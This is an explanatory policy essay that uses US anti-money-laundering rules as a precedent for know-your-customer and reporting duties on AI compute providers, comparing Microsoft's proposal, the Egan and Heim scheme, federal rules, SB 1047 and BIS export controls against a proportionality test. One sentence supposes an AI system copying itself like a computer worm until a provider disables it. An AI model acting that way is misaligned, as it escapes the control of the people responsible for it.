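# Anti-money-laundering reporting as a precedent for oversight of AI compute: the evidence on proportionality

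## Bank reporting duties, AI compute and the test of proportionality

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and many other firms to identify their customers, monitor what those customers do and report some of it to the state. Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look lawful, typically by feeding cash into the financial system, moving it between accounts until its origin is hard to trace, and then spending or investing it. In the United States these duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. Most other countries have similar laws, which follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body.

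Since 2021, US officials and AI researchers have proposed duties similar to those of banks for firms that rent out computing power. They argue that a cloud company, like a bank, deals directly with the people the government wants to know about. Banks have had such duties for half a century, and much of the evidence is discouraging. Costs are high, banks file many millions of reports, and researchers have found little measurable effect on crime. How far this record counts against the computing proposals depends on the standard used to judge them and on how much of the banking experience applies to cloud computing.

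### One customer's path through a bank

When a used-car dealership set up as a company opens an account at an American bank, the bank first verifies the customer's identity, a process known as KYC ("know your customer"). It would ask a private person for a name, date of birth, address and identification number, but it asks a company for proof of existence, such as articles of incorporation. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), the bank may check these details against documents or outside sources such as a public database, must form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, and keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

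A company can hide the person behind it, so the bank also asks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. The ownership threshold is 25 percent regardless of the company's risk, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual that US bank regulators jointly write for their examiners. The rule originally required banks to repeat this check whenever a company opened another account. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the BSA, has since waived that requirement, and in November 2026 it proposed adding the waiver to the rule, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026).

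The bank then gives the dealership a risk rating, considering what it sells, where it operates and which banking services it uses. Regulators do not prescribe a set of ratings, but FFIEC expects the bank to establish what activity is normal for the customer and use that as a baseline for spotting anything unusual. A car dealer may take a lot of cash, so the bank could well apply enhanced checks and ask about the source of the dealership's funds, its accounts and its main suppliers.

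Staff or software then compare the account with that baseline. One simple filter flags cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000; another flags deposits of $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. More complex systems compare the dealership with similar businesses or with its own past activity. Each match produces an alert, which an employee reviews and then closes or escalates.

Banks must report some activity to the government whether or not they find it suspicious. When the dealership deposits more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, the bank files a threshold report (in the US, a currency transaction report), and it must add together deposits at different branches if it knows that they belong to the same customer. According to the FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a manual from the federal deposit insurer, the report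 includes the name, address, date of birth and tax number of the person making the deposit, as well as the account and the amount. Banks may exempt government bodies, listed companies and some established businesses from these reports, but not car dealers, so a busy dealership can generate a report every week without anyone suspecting it of wrongdoing.

A suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on judgement instead. The bank must file one on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that they involve illegal activity, are designed to evade the BSA, or make no sense for this customer and have no reasonable explanation. Suppose the dealership begins to deposit $9,500 several times a week. That looks like structuring, which means splitting activity into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold, and which is itself a crime. The bank has 30 days to report after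 a review finds the activity suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. It does not have to establish that a crime took place, because FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement. It may not tell the dealership about the report. Federal law shields the bank from civil liability for reporting, so the dealership cannot sue even if the suspicion turns out to be groundless.

Both kinds of report go to the financial intelligence unit, the state body that receives and analyses them. In the US this is FinCEN, which stores them in a database. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, 327 federal, state and local agencies can search the threshold reports directly, and other agencies can ask for individual reports. An investigator interested in the dealership's owner can therefore look up what banks have reported about the owner, and may be the first person outside a bank to read any of it.

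### How the duties grew

Nobody designed this chain as a whole. Congress passed the BSA after hearings on secret foreign bank accounts, white-collar crime and organised crime, according to *Anti-Money Laundering*, in which the law professor Kathryn Judge and the economist Anil Kashyap trace the whole American history. From the start, the Act required banks to keep records in case an investigator wanted them and to send in other reports without being asked. The Act left much of the detail to the Treasury, which set the $10,000 cash threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to a GAO study summarised in regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Bankers and civil-liberties lawyers challenged the Act in court, but the Supreme Court upheld it in a series of split decisions in the 1970s.

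The war on drugs led Congress to add more laws. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* shows how each statute closed gaps in the previous one or widened it. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime and banned structuring, which customers had already learned to do. In 1988 it extended the duty to report large cash transactions to car dealers and people who handle property sales, so the dealership in the example had to file its own reports. A 1992 law introduced suspicion reports in their present form.

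FATF began in 1989, also to target drug money. After the attacks of September 2001, terrorist finance became a target too, both for FATF and in the Patriot Act, which strengthened customer identification and extended AML programmes to all financial institutions. Banks had firmly resisted some of these duties before, but Judge and Kashyap observe that the duties now met no meaningful resistance. Other countries followed, partly because being on FATF's list of deficient jurisdictions makes it harder and more expensive for a country's banks to deal with foreign ones. The criminologist Michael Levi, who has long studied the system, describes how governments extended AML duties from bankers to accountants, lawyers, notaries and estate agents, making them all "unpaid agents of the state" (Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*).

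### Compute and the firms that rent it out

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from AI accelerators, specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The largest models need tens of thousands of these chips in a single data centre. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs.

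Such data centres are expensive, so many AI developers rent computing power from firms called compute providers, usually through the cloud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest case for giving these firms a regulatory role. It lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Alibaba among the largest; smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda also rent out accelerators. The paper compares providers to banks that verify their customers, and adds that far fewer providers can support the most advanced models than there are banks. Its definition of a provider includes companies that supply computing power only to themselves, since otherwise a developer could escape any rule by owning its data centre. The definition excludes services that sell access to a finished model, where the customer does not choose what software runs.

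To send an invoice, a provider has to know who is paying, what type of chip the customer rented, how many, and for how long. Those facts already yield a ceiling on what the customer can have done:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds rented

A customer who rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) can use at most about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Real workloads run below peak speed, and at 40 percent of peak the total would be about 3.1 × 10^25. The provider can make this estimate without opening the customer's files, but cannot tell from it whether the customer ran one large training job, a hundred small ones, or a service answering questions from the public.

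Providers hold other data that can narrow this down. Heim and colleagues used interviews and published privacy policies to sort that data by how widely providers collect it and how easily a customer could disguise it.

| Kind of data | Do providers collect it already? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details: name, billing address, card, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data: hardware rented, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
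| Readings from the cluster: power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each machine: how hard its chips and memory are working | Some do | In part, probably at a cost in speed |
| Contents: code, training data, settings | No | Providers cannot normally inspect it |

The most reliable entry is the amount of compute and the least reliable is the customer's name, which is a problem for proposals that begin with identity checks. Readings from the machines show promise, since researchers have used them to train software that tells AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when an error means a false report to a regulator.

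### The test of proportionality

Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and elsewhere ask four questions about a measure that intrudes on people's rights. Does it serve a legitimate aim? Does it help to achieve that aim (suitability)? Would a less intrusive measure work as well (necessity)? Does it do more good than harm (balance)? A measure has to pass all four tests. A rule that achieves nothing is therefore disproportionate even if it imposes little burden, and so is an effective rule if a milder one would work as well.

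American law has no general test of this kind. The nearest equivalents are cost-benefit analysis, which a 1993 executive order requires of federal agencies for significant rules, and the ban on "arbitrary" and "capricious" rules in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Cost-benefit analysis compares totals, so a large enough benefit can justify a heavy burden on a few people. Courts applying the ban on arbitrary rules check whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation, but they leave the weighing of benefits and burdens to the agency. In 2018 Congress exempted export controls, the legal basis of many restrictions on AI chips, from most of even that review. A compute rule could therefore be lawful in the United States and still fail the four-step test. The test is useful here as a standard for judging policy, regardless of what a court would decide.

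Few people dispute that fighting serious crime is a legitimate aim, but the aims of AML rules have multiplied, from tax evasion to drugs, terrorism and corruption. Levi argues that it has never been clear what the system was trying to achieve. This matters for the later steps of the proportionality test, because nobody can judge whether a measure works without knowing what it is for. Compute proposals run the same risk. The purposes that Heim and colleagues mention for providers' records include catching unreported training runs, enforcing export controls, tracing blame after an accident, planning national computing policy and measuring environmental impact. Evidence that a rule serves one of these purposes does not show that it serves the others.

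Studies of crime, tests of whether identity checks stop false customers, and estimates of the interception rate (criminal money seized or confiscated, divided by estimated criminal proceeds) are all evidence on suitability. Figures on how often investigators use the reports are weaker evidence. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) relays such figures from the criminal branch of the US tax authority, but an investigator who routinely searches the database will "use" it in nearly every case, including those that would have ended the same way without it. The choice of baseline also matters. Judge and Kashyap think the American system is obviously better than having no AML rules, but find it much harder to say how it compares with realistic alternatives. For compute, where such duties are new and few, the first comparison helps in deciding whether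 to have a rule, and the second in deciding which one.

Evidence on necessity concerns which reports and checks could be dropped without loss. It includes the GAO's finding, quoted by regreport.info, that law enforcement used only a small portion of the threshold reports, as well as experience with higher thresholds and wider exemptions. Since 1970 the BSA has also included a milder option, in which the firm keeps the record and the state sees it only on request. Heim and colleagues think this would often be right for compute, with firms reporting unprompted in cases such as a large training run.

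The remaining part of the proportionality test is the balance, which draws on studies of compliance costs, lost privacy and de-risking, where banks refuse whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than the banks earn from them. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective AML rules, civil liberties and access to banking, but they believe the present system could improve a good deal before it reached that conflict. If they are right, many of its faults are failures of the necessity test, and fixing them would not require deciding how much privacy a prevented crime is worth.

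Much of the evidence needed at each step of the test does not exist. Levi notes that AML rules were never meant to meet the standard of rigour that the OECD recommends for assessing the impact of regulation, and the GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) still called for better information on effectiveness. If no effect is found, then, it may be because the rules fail or because nobody measured them properly. Under the four-step test, the state has to justify the intrusion, so this lack of evidence counts against the measure more than it would in an ordinary policy debate.

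### What one regime can show about another

AML rules are a precedent for compute oversight only as an analogy, not in the binding legal sense, and people use the analogy to support two different claims. The first is that a state can make private firms verify their customers and report on them, which fifty years of banking practice establish. The second is a prediction about what such duties would achieve or cost in a new industry. Evidence from banking supports that prediction only to the extent that the causes of the results in banking are also present in the new industry. Mayer Brown had a similar doubt about the procedures themselves. Commenting on a 2024 proposal to extend banks' identification procedures to cloud firms, it thought it would be surprising if intricate procedures could move wholesale from one industry to another.

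Structuring is common in banking because cash is easy to split, and ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000. A large training run is harder to split, since the technology that Heim and colleagues described in 2024 required the chips to be in one place. Customers might still spread work across providers or disguise it, but this would slow the work down, and the banking experience is a poor guide to how many would do it. Nor is it safe to assume that compute reports would be as useful to investigators as bank reports, because few crimes involve rented accelerators, while almost every crime for profit leaves a money trail.

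Defensive reporting, the filing of low-value reports to avoid punishment for failing to file, could arise in oversight of AI compute for the same reason it arises in banking. A bank has legal protection when it files a weak report but may be penalized for missing an important one, and by Levi's count regulators fined financial institutions $36 billion between 2008 and 2019. When the trigger is as loose as "reason to suspect", it is sensible to over-report. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required providers to report any transaction with a foreign customer that they had reason to know "could result" in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Mayer Brown pointed out that such wording could cover models that merely write text or code. With penalties for failing to report, a provider would have had the same reason as a bank to report whenever in doubt. A duty to report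 any training run above a stated number of FLOP would leave much less room for doubt.

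## How rules for AI compute have borrowed from banking

Most of the borrowing took place between May 2023, when Microsoft called for bank-style checks on the customers of powerful AI, and September 2024. By then, two research papers, a federal proposal and a California bill had each set out a version for compute providers. All of them included customer verification, but they differed on whom to check and whether the state should receive information unprompted or only on request. The American rule that took effect in November 2026 instead requires a licence before certain chips can serve certain customers, and leaves firms to find out who those customers are.

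### Microsoft's call for customer verification

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a set of duties called "KY3C" (know your customer, your cloud and your content) to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. His testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), built on a blueprint that Microsoft had published that May. The first duty, the only one that comes from banking, would require a firm that runs the cloud infrastructure for a highly capable model to know the customers who use the model, at least where the use was high-risk or sensitive. In some cases the developer would have to know its customers too. The second duty would require developers to run such models in licensed data centres, and the third would require labels on AI-made images and video.

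Smith borrowed only the identity check from banking, and the testimony did not propose that providers trace beneficial owners or send reports to the government. Smith based the steps after the identity check on cybersecurity, where large cloud firms already look for attackers among their customers, disable their accounts and screen new accounts for fraud. Providers can do all of this without informing the government.

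In making the case for borrowing from the bank rules, Smith told the senators that it was valuable to build on frameworks that had "proven themselves to be effective". He credited bank checks with enabling the authorities to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing, but offered no figures. Microsoft's support is some evidence that the burden would be manageable, because Microsoft would have to do the checking, but a company of that size is a poor guide to what a small provider could afford.

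### The Egan and Heim scheme

Later that year, Janet Egan, then at Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a much more detailed design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to make providers verify any customer whose compute use passed a set number of FLOP.

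Banks verify every customer and use the $10,000 threshold to decide which transactions to report, whereas under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would use the threshold to decide which customers to verify in depth. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have qualified. They argued that a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful, much the same complaint people make about bank reports.

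A provider adds up a customer's FLOP as the customer uses them, so it might discover only afterwards that someone had passed the threshold. Egan and Heim thought this would rarely matter. A project large enough to reach the threshold needs thousands of chips. Customers have to request that many in advance and usually negotiate with a sales team, and most customers would either start far above the threshold or never come near it. For the rest, Egan and Heim proposed warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

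The checks follow banking closely. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number and governing documents, and lists of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it would record full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from FinCEN, including its 25 percent ownership threshold. The provider would then ask in general terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. Like a bank monitoring an account, it would watch for activity that didn't match what the customer had said, such as usage typical of training from a customer who claimed only to be running a finished model.

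Egan and Heim conceded that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Providers promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing" services that make it technically impossible for the provider to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim hoped that providers could infer enough from the type of cluster, the way its chips connect and the hours used, all of which they know from the order itself.

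Reports to the government would depend on "high-risk" profiles that it would define. A customer might match one by appearing on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Another possible sign would be strong links to a country of concern, such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution there or large flows of data to and from the country. Unclear sources of funding, or a request for far more compute than developers of cutting-edge models typically use, might also match a profile.

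These profiles fall between a threshold report and a suspicion report. Deciding whether a board has "significant ties" to a country takes much more judgement than matching a name against a list, and would invite defensive reporting. Some of the signs also fit the purpose badly. Egan and Heim included customers from countries on FATF's high-risk list, which in August 2023 consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, but FATF lists countries for weak controls on illicit finance, not for anything related to AI. The customers most likely to request unusually large amounts of compute are the leading AI companies when they train bigger models. Reports on them might be useful, and Egan and Heim did want the government to know who was working at the frontier, but such reports would have little in common with a bank's report on a suspicious customer.

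Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department to receive the reports and run the scheme, drawing on the expertise of FinCEN and of Commerce's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The unit would write the rules with industry, bring in outside experts to avoid capture by the firms it regulated, and be able to order a provider to cut off a customer. It would combine several of FinCEN's roles but lack FinCEN's readership. Hundreds of police forces and other agencies search the bank reports, whereas Egan and Heim acknowledged that AI had no established bodies for policing access to the cloud.

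They worried that a customer could evade oversight by dividing a large project among several providers, so they wanted providers to share information, perhaps through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. American competition law might prevent this, so they asked the government for guidance. They had some hope that a new federal duty on companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, due to begin in January 2024, would help against shell companies, but FinCEN exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

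The paper's box on the lessons of banking covers costs and enforcement but has no figure for the effect on crime. Egan and Heim quoted an estimate that compliance cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, and gave FinCEN's proposed budget of $229 million. They described how banks largely ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers. They also covered structuring, but dated the ban to 2001, although Congress passed it in 1986. The rise in reports after 1985 is evidence that penalties produce reports, and Egan and Heim drew the natural conclusion that a compute regulator should be willing to fine. It is not evidence that the extra reports reduced money laundering. On suitability, the second step of the proportionality test, their scheme therefore rests on an analogy with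 a system whose results they did not examine.

Their argument about cost was better. They expected the burden to be low because the scheme would affect only a few customers of a few well-resourced providers. So few would be affected because the threshold is high, so the argument holds only while the threshold stays high relative to ordinary use.

### Providers as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

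Egan and Heim also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposed a wider role for compute providers, with four parts. As securers, providers would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would hold high-level information about who used how much compute. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities, certain activities and some broad properties of their AI systems. As enforcers, they would restrict or refuse service to customers who broke the rules. The paper treats reporting to the authorities as a related but distinct matter that would depend on what the law required.

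Record keeping and identity checks have obvious equivalents in banking. So does refusing service, since a bank that cannot verify a customer is not supposed to open the account. The other checks would go further than banking rules do. A bank watches payments for signs of crime, but nobody expects it to certify that a customer's business is safe. Compute providers might confirm that a developer had truthfully reported a training run above a threshold, or that a model held any licence the law required before it went into service. Heim and colleagues also suggested that a provider could disable a system that had begun to copy itself like a computer worm.

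The case for using compute providers as intermediaries has also drawn on rules outside banking. Airlines have to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and some countries make telecoms companies retain customer data. Cloud firms already have to report child sexual abuse material. These examples support the claim that a state can use private firms as intermediaries. They do not help much in predicting what compute providers would find, because an airline knows what a forbidden item looks like, while a compute provider would be looking for risks that the government had yet to define.

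The paper's most persuasive argument is that compute providers can help check what developers say about themselves. Regulators mostly rely on AI companies' own reports, and a provider's billing records give them a second source of information about the same training run. This check is weaker when the developer and provider are closely tied. Heim and colleagues noted that many leading developers either own their data centres or have partnerships with the largest providers, as OpenAI had with Microsoft. Their scheme also covers internal use, but when a firm reports on its own use, regulators have no second source.

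### Two executive orders and an unfinished rule

The American government began applying bank-style rules to cloud computing before any of these papers appeared, for reasons unrelated to AI. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud firms verify and record the identity of their foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers to attack American targets. The order also gave Commerce a power clearly derived from banking law. The Patriot Act allows the Treasury to impose "special measures" on foreign countries and banks that it considers serious money-laundering concerns, up to barring them from accounts at American banks. Order 13984 allowed Commerce to impose its own special measures on foreign countries and persons involved in using American cloud services for cyberattacks.

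The order covered all cloud infrastructure, which Egan and Heim saw as an opportunity. They proposed light checks for all customers and full due diligence only for those above the compute threshold.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from cloud providers when a foreign customer trained a highly capable AI model, and to extend identity checks to foreign firms that resold American cloud services. It also required developers of the largest models, and anyone who owned a very large computing cluster, to report directly to the government. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed collecting the reports from developers and cluster owners every quarter.

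In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a single draft rule to carry out Order 13984 and the cloud provisions of Order 14110. The rule would first require providers to have a written customer identification programme, a term taken from bank regulation. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, email, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses. For companies, they would also identify the beneficial owners, again with a 25 percent ownership threshold. The duty concerned foreign customers, but providers would have had to ask everyone to find out who was foreign. They would keep the records for two years after an account closed, compared with five in banking.

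Each provider would also have certified its programme to Commerce every year. Bank regulators send examiners, whereas the draft relied first on the provider's own certification, with Commerce able to investigate. Unlike a bank, a provider could also win exemption from the identification duty by showing that it ran a programme good enough to deter abuse of its services.

Finally, the draft would have required providers to report AI training, under a loose "could result" trigger. A provider would have had 15 days to send Commerce a report describing the foreign customer and the training run. The draft included no general duty to report suspicious customers, so this one report would have had to serve the purposes of both kinds of bank report.

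Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require reports on AI training. Order 13984 stayed in place, so the identification programme kept its legal basis, but Commerce does not appear to have finished that part either. The draft's design can therefore be studied, but there are no results to show how many reports it would have generated or how many would have been useful.

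### California's compute-cluster duties

The vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have regulated operators of large computing clusters as well as AI developers. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to log the IP addresses from which the customer connected, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

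Unlike the federal draft, the bill treated foreign and American customers alike. Operators would have to keep their records for seven years but hand them to California's attorney general only on request. The Bank Secrecy Act has contained this milder option since 1970, but the bill added a power of shutdown, which goes well beyond record keeping. The bill has an advantage over the federal draft on the necessity step of the proportionality test, since the state would see a customer's details only when it had some reason to ask.

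Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. That is an argument against using compute thresholds to measure danger, and it would also apply to the Egan and Heim scheme.

### The rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls did not cover rented computing power. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country.

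The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap by controlling the chips rather than the computing service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a firm needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the US measure of chip performance, counted across data centres that work together as one. Banks similarly add up cash deposits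 made at different branches.

Suppose a data-centre operator in Japan orders chips from an American supplier, intending to rent most of them to a Singapore company whose parent is in Shanghai. If the supplier knows this and the volume is above the limit, the supplier needs a licence. If the operator signs up the Singapore company a year after the chips arrive, the operator has to apply for one, even though it has shipped nothing. The operator must also consider its customers' customers, because a Japanese firm that rents the chips and passes the computing power on to Shanghai would be giving "indirect" access.

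Neither the supplier nor the operator can protect itself by failing to ask. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen, and officials may infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. In practice, firms therefore have to investigate, and BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which means finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, including through an intermediary.

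An earlier rule had already required licences for chips going to companies with headquarters or parents in those countries, wherever the companies operated. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (June 2026) advised exporters that complying with it meant analysing customers' ultimate beneficial ownership. The November rule extends this work to firms that rent out the chips. Unlike a bank, which tries to identify the people behind a company, an exporter needs to know which country the company's ultimate parent is based in. A Singapore company with a large Chinese minority shareholder would not need a licence on that ground alone, but the operator still has to find out about the shareholder to confirm that its stake is only a minority one.

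The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. BIS reasonably considers these harmless, but the exemption depends on what the customer is running, which providers cannot normally see. A provider that relies on it will have to trust the customer's word or demand proof.

These requirements involve verifying customers and searching for owners, but they belong to a licensing rule rather than a reporting regime. A bank that has reason to suspect a customer files a report and may keep serving the customer while the authorities decide what to do. A data centre with similar suspicions must seek a licence or turn the business away, and it need not tell BIS if it turns the business away. The government receives no regular reports on customers' computing and keeps no database of them, even though BIS (2026) announced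 that the Treasury, FinCEN's parent department, and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The reporting condition in BIS's summary concerns chip shipments. Exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need a licence, but American-owned companies there can receive chips without one if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

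It is too early to judge the rule's effects. Data centres that already served the affected companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements open to dispute.

BIS has also used licences to pass the duty of verification on to others. In January 2026 it ended its blanket refusal of licences for certain chips bound for China and began to consider applications individually. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), one condition is that recipients vet their own customers to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, such as those tied to a foreign military. This duty falls on companies in China, the country the controls are meant to restrain.

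The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would create a duty closer to the suspicion report. Exporters of controlled chips would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that chips had been diverted or tampered with. These reports would cover where the hardware is, but not what customers compute with it.

### Proposals for a FATF of AI

Egan and Heim worried that a national rule would lead the developers who cared most about privacy to leave American providers for countries with looser rules. They proposed an intergovernmental body modelled on FATF to align standards and share information about risks. FATF publishes forty recommendations, which its members write into their own laws, and names the jurisdictions that fall short. The Egmont Group, which works alongside FATF, connects 166 financial intelligence units. For compute, Egan and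 Heim thought that enforcement should start with diplomacy and rely ultimately on the threat of withholding American chips.

Robert Trager and colleagues developed the idea in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, also in 2023. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not individual firms, for meeting agreed standards of oversight. Participating states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. They modelled the organization partly on FATF and partly on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and shipping. They took from FATF its way of putting pressure on governments. The standards could include customer verification, but the mechanism would work equally well with other standards.

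When FATF began in 1989, it had an existing model to spread, because the United States had been running the Bank Secrecy Act for nineteen years. The United States has no compute reporting regime for other countries to copy, and so far it has acted alone, through export controls. BIS intends to monitor countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. This threat resembles the one behind FATF's lists, but FATF lists countries through a collective assessment against a shared standard, and BIS has neither.

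The table sets the main measures against the components of the banking model.

| Measure | Customer verification | Beneficial ownership | Threshold report | Suspicion report | International standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith, for Microsoft (2023) | Yes, for sensitive uses | No | No | No | No |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Yes, above a FLOP threshold | Yes | No; the threshold triggers checks | Partly, through "high-risk" profiles | Yes, a body like FATF |
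| Heim and colleagues (2024) | Yes, foreign and domestic customers | Through the federal identification programme | Yes, for large training runs | Providers would look for violations | Yes, through multilateral adoption |
| Commerce's draft rule (2024, never final) | Yes, foreign customers | Yes | Partly, in the report on foreign AI training | Partly, in the same report | No |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Yes, above a compute threshold | No | No; records on request | No | No |
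| BIS rule (in force since November 2026) | In effect, to avoid a breach | Yes, with a focus on headquarters and parents | No; the limit triggers a licence | No | No; US pressure on other countries |

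## Identity checks: what they catch and what passes them

Customer verification is the one part of the banking model that all of these compute measures share. It can stop a customer who gives a false identity, or one who must be refused because of their true identity, such as a company on a sanctions list. It is a much weaker defence against a real person with a clean record who acts for somebody else. Nobody can count the customers who get past the checks, since they have no reason to admit it, but three political scientists estimated how easy it is by posing as customers.

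### What a bank confirms

To verify a customer, a bank employee or software compares a person's details with a passport or driving licence, and looks up a company in the official register to confirm that it exists. The bank also searches sanctions lists for the names it has collected. If a customer shares a common name with a person on a list, someone has to work out whether they are the same person.

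Before May 2018, American banks had no duty to know who owned the companies they served. They must now identify each person who owns at least 25 percent of a company and one person who controls it, according to FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. If five partners hold 20 percent each, none of them meets the ownership threshold, and the bank records only the person in control.

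Under the rule, which FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) restates, someone acting for the company tells the bank who owns it and certifies that the information is accurate. The bank then verifies the identity of each person named. This confirms that those people exist but not that they own the company, so a stand-in with a genuine passport could pass.

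In February 2026, FinCEN waived the requirement that banks verify a customer's owners again for each new account. Banks now need to repeat the check only if they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier answers, or if their own risk procedures call for it. A bank that is just following its own review schedule can ask the customer to confirm, even orally, that nothing has changed. FinCEN acknowledged that the old repeat checks "may generate useful information", but considered them inconsistent with a system meant to focus on risk. It gave no figures on how many false owners the checks had exposed.

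### The shell-company experiments

A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and assets. Anyone can set one up online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. FATF's standards require that authorities be able to trace every company to its real owner. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms that form and sell companies ask who is buying. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries.

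The researchers sent the emails in 2010 and 2011 under the names of invented consultants who wanted a company to limit their legal liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Honest customers commonly give the same reasons. Each email asked what the company would cost and what identity documents the firm needed. The researchers made some customers look riskier by changing their home country and adding a few lines to the message. They assigned these versions to firms at random, so that a systematic difference in the replies would reflect the difference in the customer.

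They counted a reply as fully compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, partly compliant if it would accept an ordinary copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identification. A decade later they repeated the exercise with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds.

| Outcome, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
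|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused to do business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted certified photo identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no photo identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

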